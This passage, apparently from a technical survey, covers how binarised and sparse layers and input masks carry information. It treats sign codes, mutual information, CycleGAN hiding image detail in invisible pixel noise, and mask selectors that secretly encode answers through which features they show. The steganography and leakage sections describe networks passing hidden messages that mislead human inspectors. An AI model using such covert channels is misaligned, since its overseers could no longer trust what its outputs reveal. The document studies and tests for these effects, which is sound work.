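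The binary code kept virtually all the information that their method could recover from FC6, but that was already far from the whole image. At the density that Agrawal and colleagues measured, a pattern over FC6's 4,096 units can carry about 2,600 bits, whereas the raw pixels of a 227 × 227 colour image take up 1.2 million bits. The code was also not strictly binary, because the shared value was chosen for each image to preserve the length of the activation vector, so one real number survived along with the pattern.

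The strength of a unit's activation in FC6 apparently indicated how much the unit mattered, even though its exact value added little when all the units were present. When the researchers removed a random half of the activations before binarising, the reconstructions became much worse, but removing the weakest half of the non-zero activations did little harm.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights, turning the whole system into an autoencoder that learned only to rebuild its input. The images from the higher layers became much sharper, but binarising damaged them badly. They attribute the original network's robust binary code to training for classification with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. A network trained to preserve detail may therefore store it in the magnitudes that binarising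 removes.

Visible detail may also be lost even when the error changes little. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a picture of black and white stripes. A plain grey image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width, although the shifted stripes look much more like the original. A measure that gives blurred images better scores can easily miss the loss of fine texture.

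*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a clearer loss with activations that still had several levels. The experiment tried to rebuild faces from intermediate activations rounded to about 3 bits each, and rounding worsened all four measures of image quality at both depths tested. However, an early layer of a palm-print network kept enough detail at 3 bits to recover a blurred version of the palm's lines, so the amount of detail lost depends on the layer as well as the rounding.

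### Signs in newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat the AlexNet comparison on newer designs. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 540 small image classifiers of three types: plain feedforward networks, ResNets and vision transformers. They kept only the sign of each activation in the last hidden layer and classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar sign patterns. This was noticeably less accurate than the full network when the network was narrow or shallow, but the gap fell below 3 percentage points once networks were both wide and deep enough.

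Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. For feedforward networks, Göring and colleagues also replaced each unit's magnitude with that unit's average magnitude for the same sign. Even among the larger networks, the modified version could disagree with the original on up to 10% of images.

They explain the effect of width by treating each unit as a vote for or against a class. If the votes favour the right class on average, their total grows in proportion to the number of units, d. The errors from ignoring magnitudes partly cancel, so they grow only in proportion to √d. Going from 100 units to 10,000 multiplies the total vote by 100 and the error by 10. This argument is less reassuring for a sparse 0/1 layer, where units that are off contribute nothing, leaving only a few votes to average.

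Another of their experiments gave results that look more dramatic, but it did not treat signs and magnitudes equally. Flipping the signs of 20% of the units in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance. Replacing every magnitude with a random number while keeping the signs left ResNets at 93–95% on CIFAR-10. However, flipped signs caused further errors in later layers, whereas in the magnitude test the researchers restored the correct signs at each layer. The last layer therefore always received the right signs, which the first experiment had shown to be enough to identify the class. Even so, feedforward networks lost 32 to 36 points of accuracy with three of the four activation functions tested.

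Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, applied a similar test to four language models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They set every magnitude in the final hidden state to 1, keeping only the signs, and let the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The models kept 56–94% of their top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right token is among the five most likely predictions. Shuffling the signs among the units reduced this accuracy to zero. The pattern of signs therefore carries a great deal of information, but discarding the magnitudes can still cause a substantial loss of accuracy, up to 44% in these models.

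Here too, magnitude helped to identify the units that mattered. Using only the signs of the 800 units with the largest magnitudes worked at least as well as using all the signs. A person who sees only a dense pattern of signs can't tell which 800 these are. In a sparse binary layer, g has to make this selection itself.

All these experiments binarised networks that had been trained with real values, so they probably overstate the loss for a layer trained to be binary, where training can find patterns that compensate. The choice of the two values also matters. Gao and colleagues limited each part of their small code models to two values, and used the average activation on each side of a threshold rather than 0 and 1. For language-model activations, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction loss between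 a binarised autoencoder and its baselines.

### Counting the information exactly

Tests like these measure what a particular decoder can extract, and a better one might extract more. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) checks this on black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which have only 512 possible values, so the true amount of information is known. The rank correlation between reconstruction quality and the information retained was 0.97 with the best possible decoder but 0.85 with a linear one.

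Mutual information doesn't depend on a decoder. It measures how many bits the layer provides about the input:

I(x; m) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H(m) is the entropy of the layer, the average of log₂(1/p) over its patterns, where p is how often each pattern occurs. H(m | x) is the uncertainty that remains about m once x is known. If g involves no randomness, H(m | x) is zero and the mutual information is H(m).

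A binary layer might receive eight images, four of the digit 0 and four of the digit 1. If all the zeros produce pattern A, two of the ones produce B, and the other two produce C and D, the entropy of the patterns is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Of these, 1 bit identifies the digit and the other 0.75 bits distinguish versions of the same digit. With a binary layer, calculating these figures only requires counting how many images of each digit produce each pattern.

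With a real-valued layer, the same calculation nearly always gives a useless answer. Two images might produce activations of 0.3000001 and 0.3000002, which count as different patterns. Each of the eight images would then have its own pattern, so the result would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether the network was well trained or random. For inputs that vary continuously, the mutual information can be infinite.

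Researchers have often estimated how much information a layer carries by sorting its activations into bins after training. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the dispute that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first gain information about the answer (the fitting phase) and then discard information about the input (the compression phase), and suggested that compression helps networks generalise. Saxe and colleagues found no compression in networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and each side questioned the other's estimates. When Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the calculations with different numbers of bins, the results changed considerably.

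They put the rounding inside the network. During training, each activation was rounded to one of 256 values before passing to the next layer, so the recorded values were the ones the network used. They took all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, each with a yes/no answer, trained a small network on 80% of them and measured the information over the full set, repeating this 50 times. The fitting phase appeared in every layer whose information varied enough to show it. Compression appeared in the output layer, and in the last hidden layer when the units used tanh, an S-shaped function, but not in hidden layers with ReLU. The disagreement therefore came partly from real differences between networks, and exact measurement didn't settle whether compression is a general feature of learning.

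The method also reveals little about layers that lose almost no information, a limit that matters for binary layers. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained informative results only from a network that narrowed to two units, and its accuracy was about 90%. Two units with 256 values each can carry 16 bits, slightly less than the 16.1 bits needed to give each of MNIST's 70,000 images its own code. Wider networks exceeded 95% accuracy, but even with rounding they lost so little information that the measured value was at its maximum in nearly every layer.

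A wide binary layer can also reach this maximum. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) found that in well-trained classifiers, most on/off patterns belonged to no more than one training example. This isn't surprising, since telling 50,000 images apart takes only 15.6 bits. If every image has its own pattern, the entropy depends only on how many images the researchers used. Exact mutual information becomes useful when the layer is small or sparse enough that different images share patterns. Even then, it doesn't measure whether a person could understand the patterns.

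### Large and sparse, or small and dense

A sparse layer can be better than a dense one at passing information on, even though the capacity formula gives dense layers a higher capacity. *Binary Autoencoder with Random Binary Weights* (Osaulenko, 2020) studies this in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its inputs, hidden units and weights are all 0 or 1, and the weights are random. Each hidden unit counts the active inputs connected to it and turns on if the count reaches a threshold. The same connections, used in reverse with another threshold, then rebuild the input.

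With 50 inputs and 150 hidden units, the rebuilt input had the fewest errors when 20–30% of the hidden units were on. As the hidden layer grew, the error fell, and so did the percentage of active units that minimised it. Another method chose active units one at a time to correct the remaining errors. It eliminated the error once the hidden layer was about three times as large as the input, with fewer than 5% of the hidden units on.

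To see why sparsity helped, Osaulenko ran all of the roughly one million possible inputs through a network with 20 inputs and 30 hidden units. The hidden layer carried the most information when half its units were on, as the capacity formula suggests. But the information that reached the rebuilt input peaked at a lower density. Sparser patterns carried less information, but the decoder lost less of it, because it could only add up connections and apply a threshold and so couldn't use all the information in a dense pattern.

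Osaulenko describes this as a trade-off between memory and computation. A designer can use many units with a simple decoder, or fewer units with a decoder that computes more. For example, letting the decoder respond to pairs of active units preserved more information without enlarging the hidden layer. The fruit fly's brain seems to use the first approach for smells. Signals from 50 neurons spread to 2,000 cells, of which about 5% are active at a time. A pattern with 100 of 2,000 cells on can carry about 568 bits, more than eleven times what 50 on/off inputs can supply.

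The trade-off suggests that the binarised layer may need to be large and sparse if h is to be simple enough for a person to follow. If h is a deep network, it can decode a dense pattern, but this only moves the difficulty from the layer to h. Sparsity also had a drawback, because similar inputs produced the most similar hidden patterns when about half the units were on.

The evidence is limited to random inputs and untrained weights. The network also adjusted its thresholds for each input, and Osaulenko acknowledges that the hidden pattern doesn't determine the rebuilt input without the decoder's threshold, so some information bypassed the binary code.

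### Information that a person cannot see

A layer that looks like a picture may also carry information that isn't visible in the picture. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an example of this in CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded both realistic maps and accurate reconstruction of the original photographs. In the notation used here, the first network is g, the map is m, the second network is h, and the desired output y is the input x itself.

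The photographs rebuilt from the street maps were nearly identical to the originals, even though a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. One rebuilt photograph exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey. Increasing the contrast revealed faint variations from pixel to pixel in the grey area.

Chu and colleagues confirmed that these variations mattered by adding noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too weak to see, changed the rebuilt photographs almost as much as any stronger noise did. Ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over a few pixels had little effect, which suggests that the second network relied more on fine variations than on the visible streets and buildings. They could also make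 the network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint signal to almost any map.

The hidden code was also not confined to the location of what it encoded. Adding a tree to a field in the photograph changed the map well beyond the tree's location, although the tree still reappeared when the researchers masked those distant changes. A real-valued layer can therefore have the same shape as the input and look convincing, yet still mislead a person about what it contains and where.

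If each pixel can take any of four neighbouring brightness levels without a visible difference, it can carry 2 hidden bits. A 28 × 28 layer could then carry 1,568 hidden bits, twice the full capacity of a binary layer of the same size.

Binarising closes this channel if h receives the hard values, because values that are exactly 0 or 1 leave no room for faint differences. But g can still pass information through the positions of the ones. Suppose a 28 × 28 layer contains 20 well-separated ones, and g can move each to any of the nine positions in the 3 × 3 square around it. The picture would look much the same to a person, but shifting two of the ones would be enough to encode a digit, and shifting all 20 could carry 20 × log₂ 9, or about 63 bits, nearly half of the layer's 131.

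Whether a network learns to use this channel depends on what training rewards. CycleGAN's loss penalised every difference from the original photograph, which strongly favoured hiding detail. A classifier needs to pass on only the answer, but a sparsity penalty favours encoding it in as few marks as possible. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the extra information a separate channel, to reduce the incentive to hide it in the map. Gupta and colleagues restrict each mark to a small window of the input, which also helps because a mark's position can then encode only what is nearby. If the window contains a whole digit, though, a slight shift in the mark's position can still encode which digit it is.

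## Does a binary mask over the input show what the network used?

A binary mask over the input shows what h received, but not everything the network used, because g processes the whole input to select what h sees. The mask seems safer to interpret than a map of abstract marks, since a person can look at the same pixels or words that h receives. But if h recognises a digit from twelve visible pixels, the hidden pixels may still have affected the result by influencing which twelve g selected.

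### Selector and predictor

In these networks, g is called the selector and h the predictor, and most methods train them together. The selector reads every feature of the input (every pixel, word or column of a table) and gives each one a probability of staying visible. A hard threshold or a random draw turns the probabilities into a mask m of zeros and ones. The program replaces the hidden features with a fixed value, usually zero, and the predictor answers from the result. The loss for one input is

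−log h(y | x ⊙ m) + λ × (number of ones in m)

where h(y | x ⊙ m) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y. The first term is the prediction error and the second is a price of λ for each visible feature. Suppose λ = 0.05. A pixel that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the first term by 0.118, so it is worth its price. A pixel that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 saves only 0.022, so hiding it lowers the loss.

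Hide-and-Seek, a 2020 method by Tagaris and Stafylopatis, follows this design. Its selector is a convolutional autoencoder that outputs one value per pixel, and its predictor is an ordinary image classifier. The best network for each set of images masked nearly all of the pixels.

| Images | Pixels hidden | Pixels left visible | Share of an ordinary classifier's accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | about 12 of 784 | 98.8% |
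| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.7% | about 10 of 784 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | about 39 of 1,024 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 95.5% | about 46 of 1,024 | 92.5% |

Tagaris and Stafylopatis conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading. Results on the two easier datasets were consistently good, but on CIFAR-10 only about one run in three came close to the figures in the table.

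Two earlier methods use the same design with different sparsity rules. L2X, from *Learning to Explain* (2018), leaves exactly k features of every input visible, aiming for those that share the most information with a model's response. During training, it chooses them with k soft draws from the Concrete distribution. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced soon afterwards, switches each feature on or off independently and penalises each one it switches on, so the number of visible features can vary between inputs. It trains the selector with REINFORCE and uses a second network, which receives the whole input, as the baseline.

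### 96% accuracy from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on MNIST with a single visible pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, against 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. Instead, the selector classified the digit itself and revealed a pixel at a position that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. The 784 possible positions are more than enough to encode ten digits.

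They tried values of k from 1 to 200 and kept the smallest that gave an accuracy within 5% of the full network's. This rule favours codes, because a code needs fewer pixels than real evidence. But anyone looking for the most concise explanation would choose k in much the same way.

Their Lemma 1 shows that a code of this kind minimises the loss when the input fully determines the answer, the number of possible answers K is no larger than the number of features D, and the penalty rises with the number of visible features. Under these conditions, an optimal selector and predictor never show more than one feature of any input.

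The proof works by counting masks. To identify one of K answers, the masked input has to carry log₂ K bits. The number of masks with at most n ones is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

With n = 1 this comes to 1 + D (the empty mask and D masks with a single one), which is more than K. The selector can therefore compute the answer and turn on feature 1 for the first answer, feature 2 for the second, and so on. The predictor reads the answer from the position and ignores the feature's value. The prediction error is then zero, so a solution that shows two or more features of an input incurs a larger penalty without reducing the error. For ten digits, nine single-pixel masks and the empty mask are enough.

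The lemma assumes that the selector is powerful enough to classify the input and that the predictor can tell exactly which features are hidden. The second assumption holds if a special symbol replaces hidden features. If zeros replace them instead, a visible black pixel looks the same as a hidden one, so the code can only use lit pixels. The lemma also describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

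A similar argument works when the input leaves the answer uncertain, because each mask can stand for a list of probabilities, one for each answer. There are 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels out of 784, so the selector could pass on very fine-grained probabilities while showing almost none of the input.

Nothing in the 2020 Hide-and-Seek method prevents such a code. A mask with 12 visible pixels out of 784 can carry about 86 bits. The selector for the smaller images had 585,677 weights, about three times as many as the smallest predictor, and Tagaris and Stafylopatis recommend giving it enough capacity to extract the features needed for classification. One of their CIFAR-10 networks hid 99.8% of the pixels, leaving two or three visible, but kept 43% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy. That is suspicious, but they report no test of whether any of their networks used a code.

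### Features that only choose the branch

A second problem is harder to notice because every feature the mask shows is relevant. It arises when one feature determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart may be the best guide to the risk of death. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can leave out the troponin result even though it matters for every patient.

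A simpler case has eleven features. If x₁₁ is negative, the answer depends on x₁ and x₂, and otherwise it depends on x₃ to x₆. One selector shows x₁₁ together with the relevant group, and another shows only the group. Both allow equally good predictions, because whichever group is visible also indicates which rule applies. But the second selector shows one feature fewer, so its penalty is lower by λ on every input. Lemma 2 of Jethani and colleagues generalises this to any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. At the optimum, the mask never includes a feature that appears only in the branching decisions.

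In their experiments on three datasets of this type, L2X selected x₁₁ for 24–62% of inputs and INVASE for 38–47%, while the lemma predicts 0%. They attribute the difference to incomplete training for INVASE and, for L2X, to values of k that let it select an extra feature.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that this can happen even if the branches don't use different features. Their method has almost the same name as the 2020 one but works differently. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cool day. If the predictor learns to treat "hidden" as "warm", it is always right, even though the mask omits the only relevant feature on every warm day.

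The same trick works for any feature that matters only through the range it falls in. The selector loses no accuracy by hiding the feature whenever it falls in its most common range. In the data that Ellinson and colleagues used, x₁₁ was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the selector could hide it half the time. INVASE marked it as important for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, close to the 50% that the theory suggests.

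### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned these examples into a general definition. They illustrate it with two independent random bits, x₁ and x₂, whose sum is the answer. One bit alone does not determine the sum, yet their selector allows perfect predictions while showing at most one bit.

| x₁, x₂ | Answer | What the predictor receives |
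|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1, x₂ hidden |
| 0, 1 | 1 | x₁ hidden, x₂ = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | x₁ hidden, x₂ = 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | both hidden |

A selector has label leakage if knowing which features it chose to show changes the probability of the answer, beyond what the visible values already reveal. There is no label leakage if, for every possible case,

p(y | visible values) = p(y | visible values, mask)

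In the first row, x₁ = 1 alone leaves the answer equally likely to be 1 or 2, but anyone who also knows how this selector works can be certain that the answer is 2.

Feature leakage is the same thing for hidden features. There is none if

p(hidden values | visible values) = p(hidden values | visible values, mask)

In the first row, a reader can't infer anything about x₂ from x₁ = 1, but can infer that x₂ is 1 from the choice to show x₁. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that preventing label leakage requires preventing feature leakage too, because hidden features are normally related to the answer.

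They then prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each mask depends only on the values that the mask leaves visible. To show that a selector leaks, it is therefore enough to find two inputs that agree on the features a mask leaves visible but have different probabilities of receiving that mask. Here, (1, 1) and (1, 0) agree on x₁, but only the first gets the mask that shows x₁.

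This condition is very strict. A mask that shows exactly the inked pixels of a handwritten digit violates it, because its pattern reveals that every hidden pixel is blank. This leak is harmless because a person looking at the mask would learn the same thing. Leakage makes an explanation misleading when the predictor relies on a pattern whose meaning the viewer doesn't know.

### Revealing features one at a time

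Oosterhuis and colleagues propose sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) to meet the condition. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features it has already revealed, and either reveals more or stops. It can never hide a feature again, so the values that remain hidden can't have influenced the mask.

Suppose the answer is the product of two bits. SUWR can reveal x₁ first. If x₁ is 0, the product must be 0, so it stops. If x₁ is 1, it reveals x₂ as well. It always gets the right answer and reveals 1.5 bits on average. The order in which it reveals them is itself an explanation.

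Existing methods were tested on ten random bits arranged in five pairs. The answer was found by multiplying the two bits in each pair, adding the five products and squaring the sum. The problem was small enough to calculate the best accuracy that any selector without leakage could reach with a given number of visible bits. L2X, INVASE, TabNet (a network with a built-in selector) and REAL-X, which the next part describes, all beat this limit, so they must have leaked. TabNet made perfect predictions from two bits, although the answer depended on all five pairs. One way to find the answer without leakage is to reveal one bit of each pair, and the other only if the first is 1, which takes 7.5 bits on average. SUWR stayed within the limit and came close to it.

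Avoiding leakage didn't reduce accuracy on new data. On a standard set of artificial problems, SUWR predicted test examples at least as well as the other methods, and clearly better when one feature determined the branch. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a network more ways to overfit. On images of clothing, SUWR identified a pair of trousers from two patches of 3 × 3 pixels. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that used the same ten patches of every image.

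The main drawback of SUWR is that it must select its first patch before any of the image is revealed, and so in the same way for every image. This works for clothing that is always centred in the frame. If the relevant object could be anywhere in a large photograph, SUWR would have to search for it, and every patch revealed along the way would stay in the mask, so the method can't produce a small mask drawn tightly around an object regardless of its position. Each step also needs another run of the selector.

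### Training the predictor on random masks

Another approach gives the selector the whole input but prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random masks that show each feature with probability ½. These masks are independent of the input, so their patterns carry no information about the answer, and the predictor learns to answer from the visible values. The selector then learns to choose as few features as possible for this predictor, which never adjusts to the selector's choices.

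EVAL-X applies the same idea to testing selectors. It trains a separate evaluator on random masks, then measures how accurately the evaluator predicts from the features a selector chose. Jethani and colleagues explain why two more obvious tests are worse. A classifier trained on whole images may behave unpredictably on a mostly blank image, and a new classifier trained on the selector's own masked images could learn the code.

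These are the MNIST results. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's training procedure but trains the predictor jointly with the selector.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X is the most informative, because they differ mainly in how the predictor learns. BASE-X showed few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, apparently using a nearly empty mask as a code for them. REAL-X picked pixels along the strokes or in places that help tell digits apart.

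A second test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' masks for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists' rankings are useful evidence because they don't depend on EVAL-X, which may favour REAL-X since it trains its evaluator the same way REAL-X trains its predictor.

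EVAL-X is also less reliable for very sparse masks. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability ½, a random mask shows about 392 of them, with a standard deviation of only 14, so training will almost never include a mask with one pixel or twelve. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of 11 features, and found only small differences, but they couldn't do this for images. A low score for a very sparse mask may therefore mean that the selector used a code, or that the evaluator handles nearly blank images badly. The conclusion that L2X used a code is still safe, because one pixel's brightness can't identify a digit.

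### Choosing evidence to suit the answer

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it leaks. They disagree mostly about what counts as leakage. REAL-X's predictor can't learn a code, but the selector still receives the whole input and can select the features that lead the predictor to the right answer.

The sum of two random bits shows how a mask can leak the answer. A predictor trained on random masks to minimise squared error learns to output 1 when both bits are hidden, 1.5 when only a 1 is visible, and 0.5 when only a 0 is visible. If the bits differ, the selector can hide both, and the prediction of 1 is exactly right. If they are the same, it can show one of them, and the prediction is off by 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.125, with half a bit visible on average. Without leakage, the lowest possible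 error for half a visible bit is 0.375. The predictor's outputs are correct for random masks, but the error falls below this limit because the selector uses the sum to choose which bits to show.

EVAL-X can't detect this kind of leakage, because its evaluator would make the same guesses. A mask that gives better predictions than the full input is a warning sign. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found this in methods that explain a model after training by selecting features for a particular class. When that class was the true one, the selected features predicted it better than all the features did. Errors in the evaluation model were too small to explain the difference, so leakage was the likely cause.

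### Replacing hidden features with random draws

If hidden features are set to a fixed value such as zero, the predictor can easily detect which ones are hidden. Hide&Seek, a 2026 method by Ellinson and colleagues, replaces each hidden feature with a random value typical of that feature. If a hidden temperature is replaced with an ordinary one, the predictor can't use the fact that it was hidden as a signal for "warm". The selector and predictor can then train together, which is faster than REAL-X's approach and doesn't require a predictor that works with every possible mask.

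The method also uses graded masks. For each feature, the predictor receives

z = m × x + (1 − m) × r

where r is the random replacement and m can be any number from 0 to 1. This makes the whole network differentiable, so it needs none of the substitute gradients that a hard mask requires. The price on visible features starts at zero and grows with the square of the training time. After training, a feature counts as important if its m is above 0.5.

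Ellinson and colleagues compared the methods on three artificial problems in which x₁₁ determines the branch. Each range spans the medians for the three problems.

| | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features found | 97–99% | 88–98% | 83–90% | 44–53% |
| Share of selected features that were irrelevant | 3–4% | 4–15% | 1–9% | 47–65% |
| Inputs for which x₁₁ was found | 100% | 100% | about 51% | about 58% |
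| Typical run time | 5 seconds | 76 seconds | 79 minutes | 3 seconds |

L2X's share of irrelevant features is inflated because it had to select five features even when only three mattered. INVASE missed relevant features almost entirely because of leakage. When the researchers added x₁₁ back wherever INVASE had left it out, its selections included at least 99.8% of the relevant features.

When features are correlated, values replaced by independent random draws could in theory be detectable because they might not fit the others, just as a temperature of 30 °C doesn't fit with snowfall. However, Hide&Seek still found x₁₁ for more than 99.4% of inputs when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. It did less well on real credit-card data with artificial labels. In the three problems with a branching feature, 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, although its overall scores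 were better than those of INVASE and REAL-X. In one of the problems without branching, INVASE found all the relevant features, while Hide&Seek found only 67%.

A binary mask can leak information about the features it hides, even when their replacements are drawn from the correct distribution. Ellinson and colleagues argue that such leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, because the predictor's inputs would then have the same distribution as real data. But their proof treats the choice of visible features as fixed, while the selector makes that choice based on the input. Suppose the only feature is a fair coin flip, and the selector shows it when it is 1 and replaces it with another fair coin flip when it is 0. The predictor then receives a 1 three quarters of the time instead of half, and whenever it receives a 0,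 the true value must have been 0. Ellinson and colleagues point out the same problem with another way of generating replacements that they tried.

The graded mask is also a problem because the layer is no longer strictly binary. A feature with m = 0.4 counts as unimportant, but 40% of its value still reaches the predictor, which is sometimes enough to recover the full value. If a pixel can only be 0 or 1 and m = 0.1, the predictor receives z = 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, each of which comes from a different combination of the true value and the replacement. The predictor could therefore identify the true pixel every time, although 90% of it is supposedly hidden. The artificial problems used continuous values, which random noise obscures much better. To find out whether the small mask values mattered for black-and-white images, one would have to round the mask to zeros and ones and run the predictor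 again.

### Masks for a frozen classifier

All of these methods train a predictor to work with masked inputs. One can instead freeze the weights of a finished classifier and train only the selector. The classifier then can't learn a private code with the selector, and the mask explains a network that people may already be using rather than one designed to produce masks.

*Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019), an early version, used graded masks. On film reviews, masking the words lowered the accuracy of a frozen classifier from 84.7% to 81.8%. In a network that predicted how well chemicals dissolve, masking slightly reduced the error, from 0.846 to 0.831. This reduction may be a small case of the warning sign described above, with the selector adding information of its own.

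Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to produce binary masks that explain a frozen image classifier. Their loss penalises each visible pixel and includes the term |m − m²|, which is zero only when m is 0 or 1. It also penalises boundaries between visible and hidden areas, which discourages scattered specks. Other terms keep the classifier's answer, its probabilities and its activations in several hidden layers close to those for the full image. Matching the activations is sensible because a masked image could otherwise produce the same answer through completely different activations. The last term penalises the mask if the answer changes when the hidden area is filled with random noise.

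The mask kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog and about 2% in one of an otter, mostly the face and fur. The masks can also suggest why a classifier made a mistake. When the classifier labelled a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, the mask showed almost only the decorative print on the seat.

In *EXP-CAM* (2025), Suhail, Anand and Sethi extended the method to other classifiers, training a new mask generator for each image. Masking the image often raised the classifier's confidence sharply, from 0.26 to 0.53 for the dog and from 0.22 to 0.78 for a window shade with a bird in front of it. They attributed the rise for the dog to the removal of irrelevant background. But in the second photograph, the mask hid the bird and confidence more than tripled, so the hidden pixels had probably counted against "window shade". The mask showed evidence for that label and left out evidence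 against it, although the classifier had presumably used both.

The mask's shape can still carry some information when the classifier is frozen. The classifier may respond to the outline of the visible area, and the selector can learn which outlines produce the right answer. Images that are 95% blank are also unlike the ordinary photographs a classifier is trained on, so its response to one may not reflect how it handles the complete image. Filling the hidden area with noise makes the answer less dependent on one kind of background, but a patch of fur surrounded by random noise is just as unlike the training photographs.

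The mask also depends on the weight given to the penalty on visible pixels. Suhail and colleagues used weights from 5.3 to 80 in their examples, and lowering the weight could expand a mask from a small patch to the whole object. Each of these masks may show enough of the image for the classifier to give its answer, so none can be singled out as the part it used. The published results are individual examples, without scores over a whole dataset to show how often the masks are reliable.

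### What a mask establishes

If the selector and predictor were trained together and nobody tested for leakage, high accuracy shows only that the two networks can solve the task while passing on a few features. It doesn't show that the values of those features mattered, or that the hidden features didn't. This limit applies to the results of the 2020 Hide-and-Seek method. Its masks may well mark informative pixels, but the accuracy and the share of pixels hidden would look just as good if the masks were codes for the selector's answer.

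If a predictor or evaluator trained on random masks can also answer from the visible features, those features contain evidence for the answer. REAL-X's masks for MNIST largely pass this test, with 86.7% accuracy. The selector may still have left out evidence for a different answer, so the mask supports the claim that the visible pixels are enough to suggest a 3, but not that the other pixels made no difference.

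That second claim is justified only if the mask doesn't depend on anything it hides. SUWR guarantees this by design. For other selectors, a researcher can look for violations by changing only the hidden pixels and rerunning the selector. If the mask changes, the hidden pixels influenced it and may have influenced the answer through it.

If the classifier is frozen, a successful mask shows that the visible pixels are sufficient for that classifier when the rest of the image is blank or noisy. Testing whether the classifier relied on those pixels in the original photograph also requires replacing them with plausible alternatives, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

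## When does a sparse spatial layer recover the real intermediate concepts?

A selector that reads the whole input can compute the answer before selecting what to show. *Sparling* makes this much harder by computing each mark from a small window of the input and allowing very few marks. Gupta and colleagues found that, under the right conditions, these two limits lead a network to put its marks on the real concepts, even without labels for what the concepts are or where they occur.

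In the digit task, the network trains only on pairs of an image and an answer, such as a picture of six scattered digits and the sequence 072634. It never receives a digit's position or a picture of a single digit. The hope is that its middle layer will still come to resemble the ideal 100 × 100 × 10 map described earlier.

The first half of the network, g, has eight convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and each layer widens the window by two pixels, so each output of g depends on a 17 × 17 window of the image. That is large enough to recognise a digit but far too small to cover the whole circle, so g can't put the digits in order. The second half, h, orders them with a transformer, a type of network that can combine information from every position. This half is a deep network and remains opaque.

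Nobody assigns digits to channels in advance, so the sixes might end up in channel C. To score the marks, Gupta and colleagues match channels to digits in the way that gives the fewest errors. They then count false marks (outside every digit), missed digits, and confused marks (on a digit but in another digit's channel). A mark is correct if it falls anywhere within the rectangle around its digit. If several marks fall on one digit, only the strongest counts towards confusion.

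Over nine training runs, 1.5% of marks were false, 0.4% of digits were missed and 1.2% of marks were confused. The error in the answers was 0.74%, measured as the number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to correct them, divided by the length of the sequence. The layer's density was 0.0050%, just above the ideal map's 0.0045%.

### Raising the threshold during training

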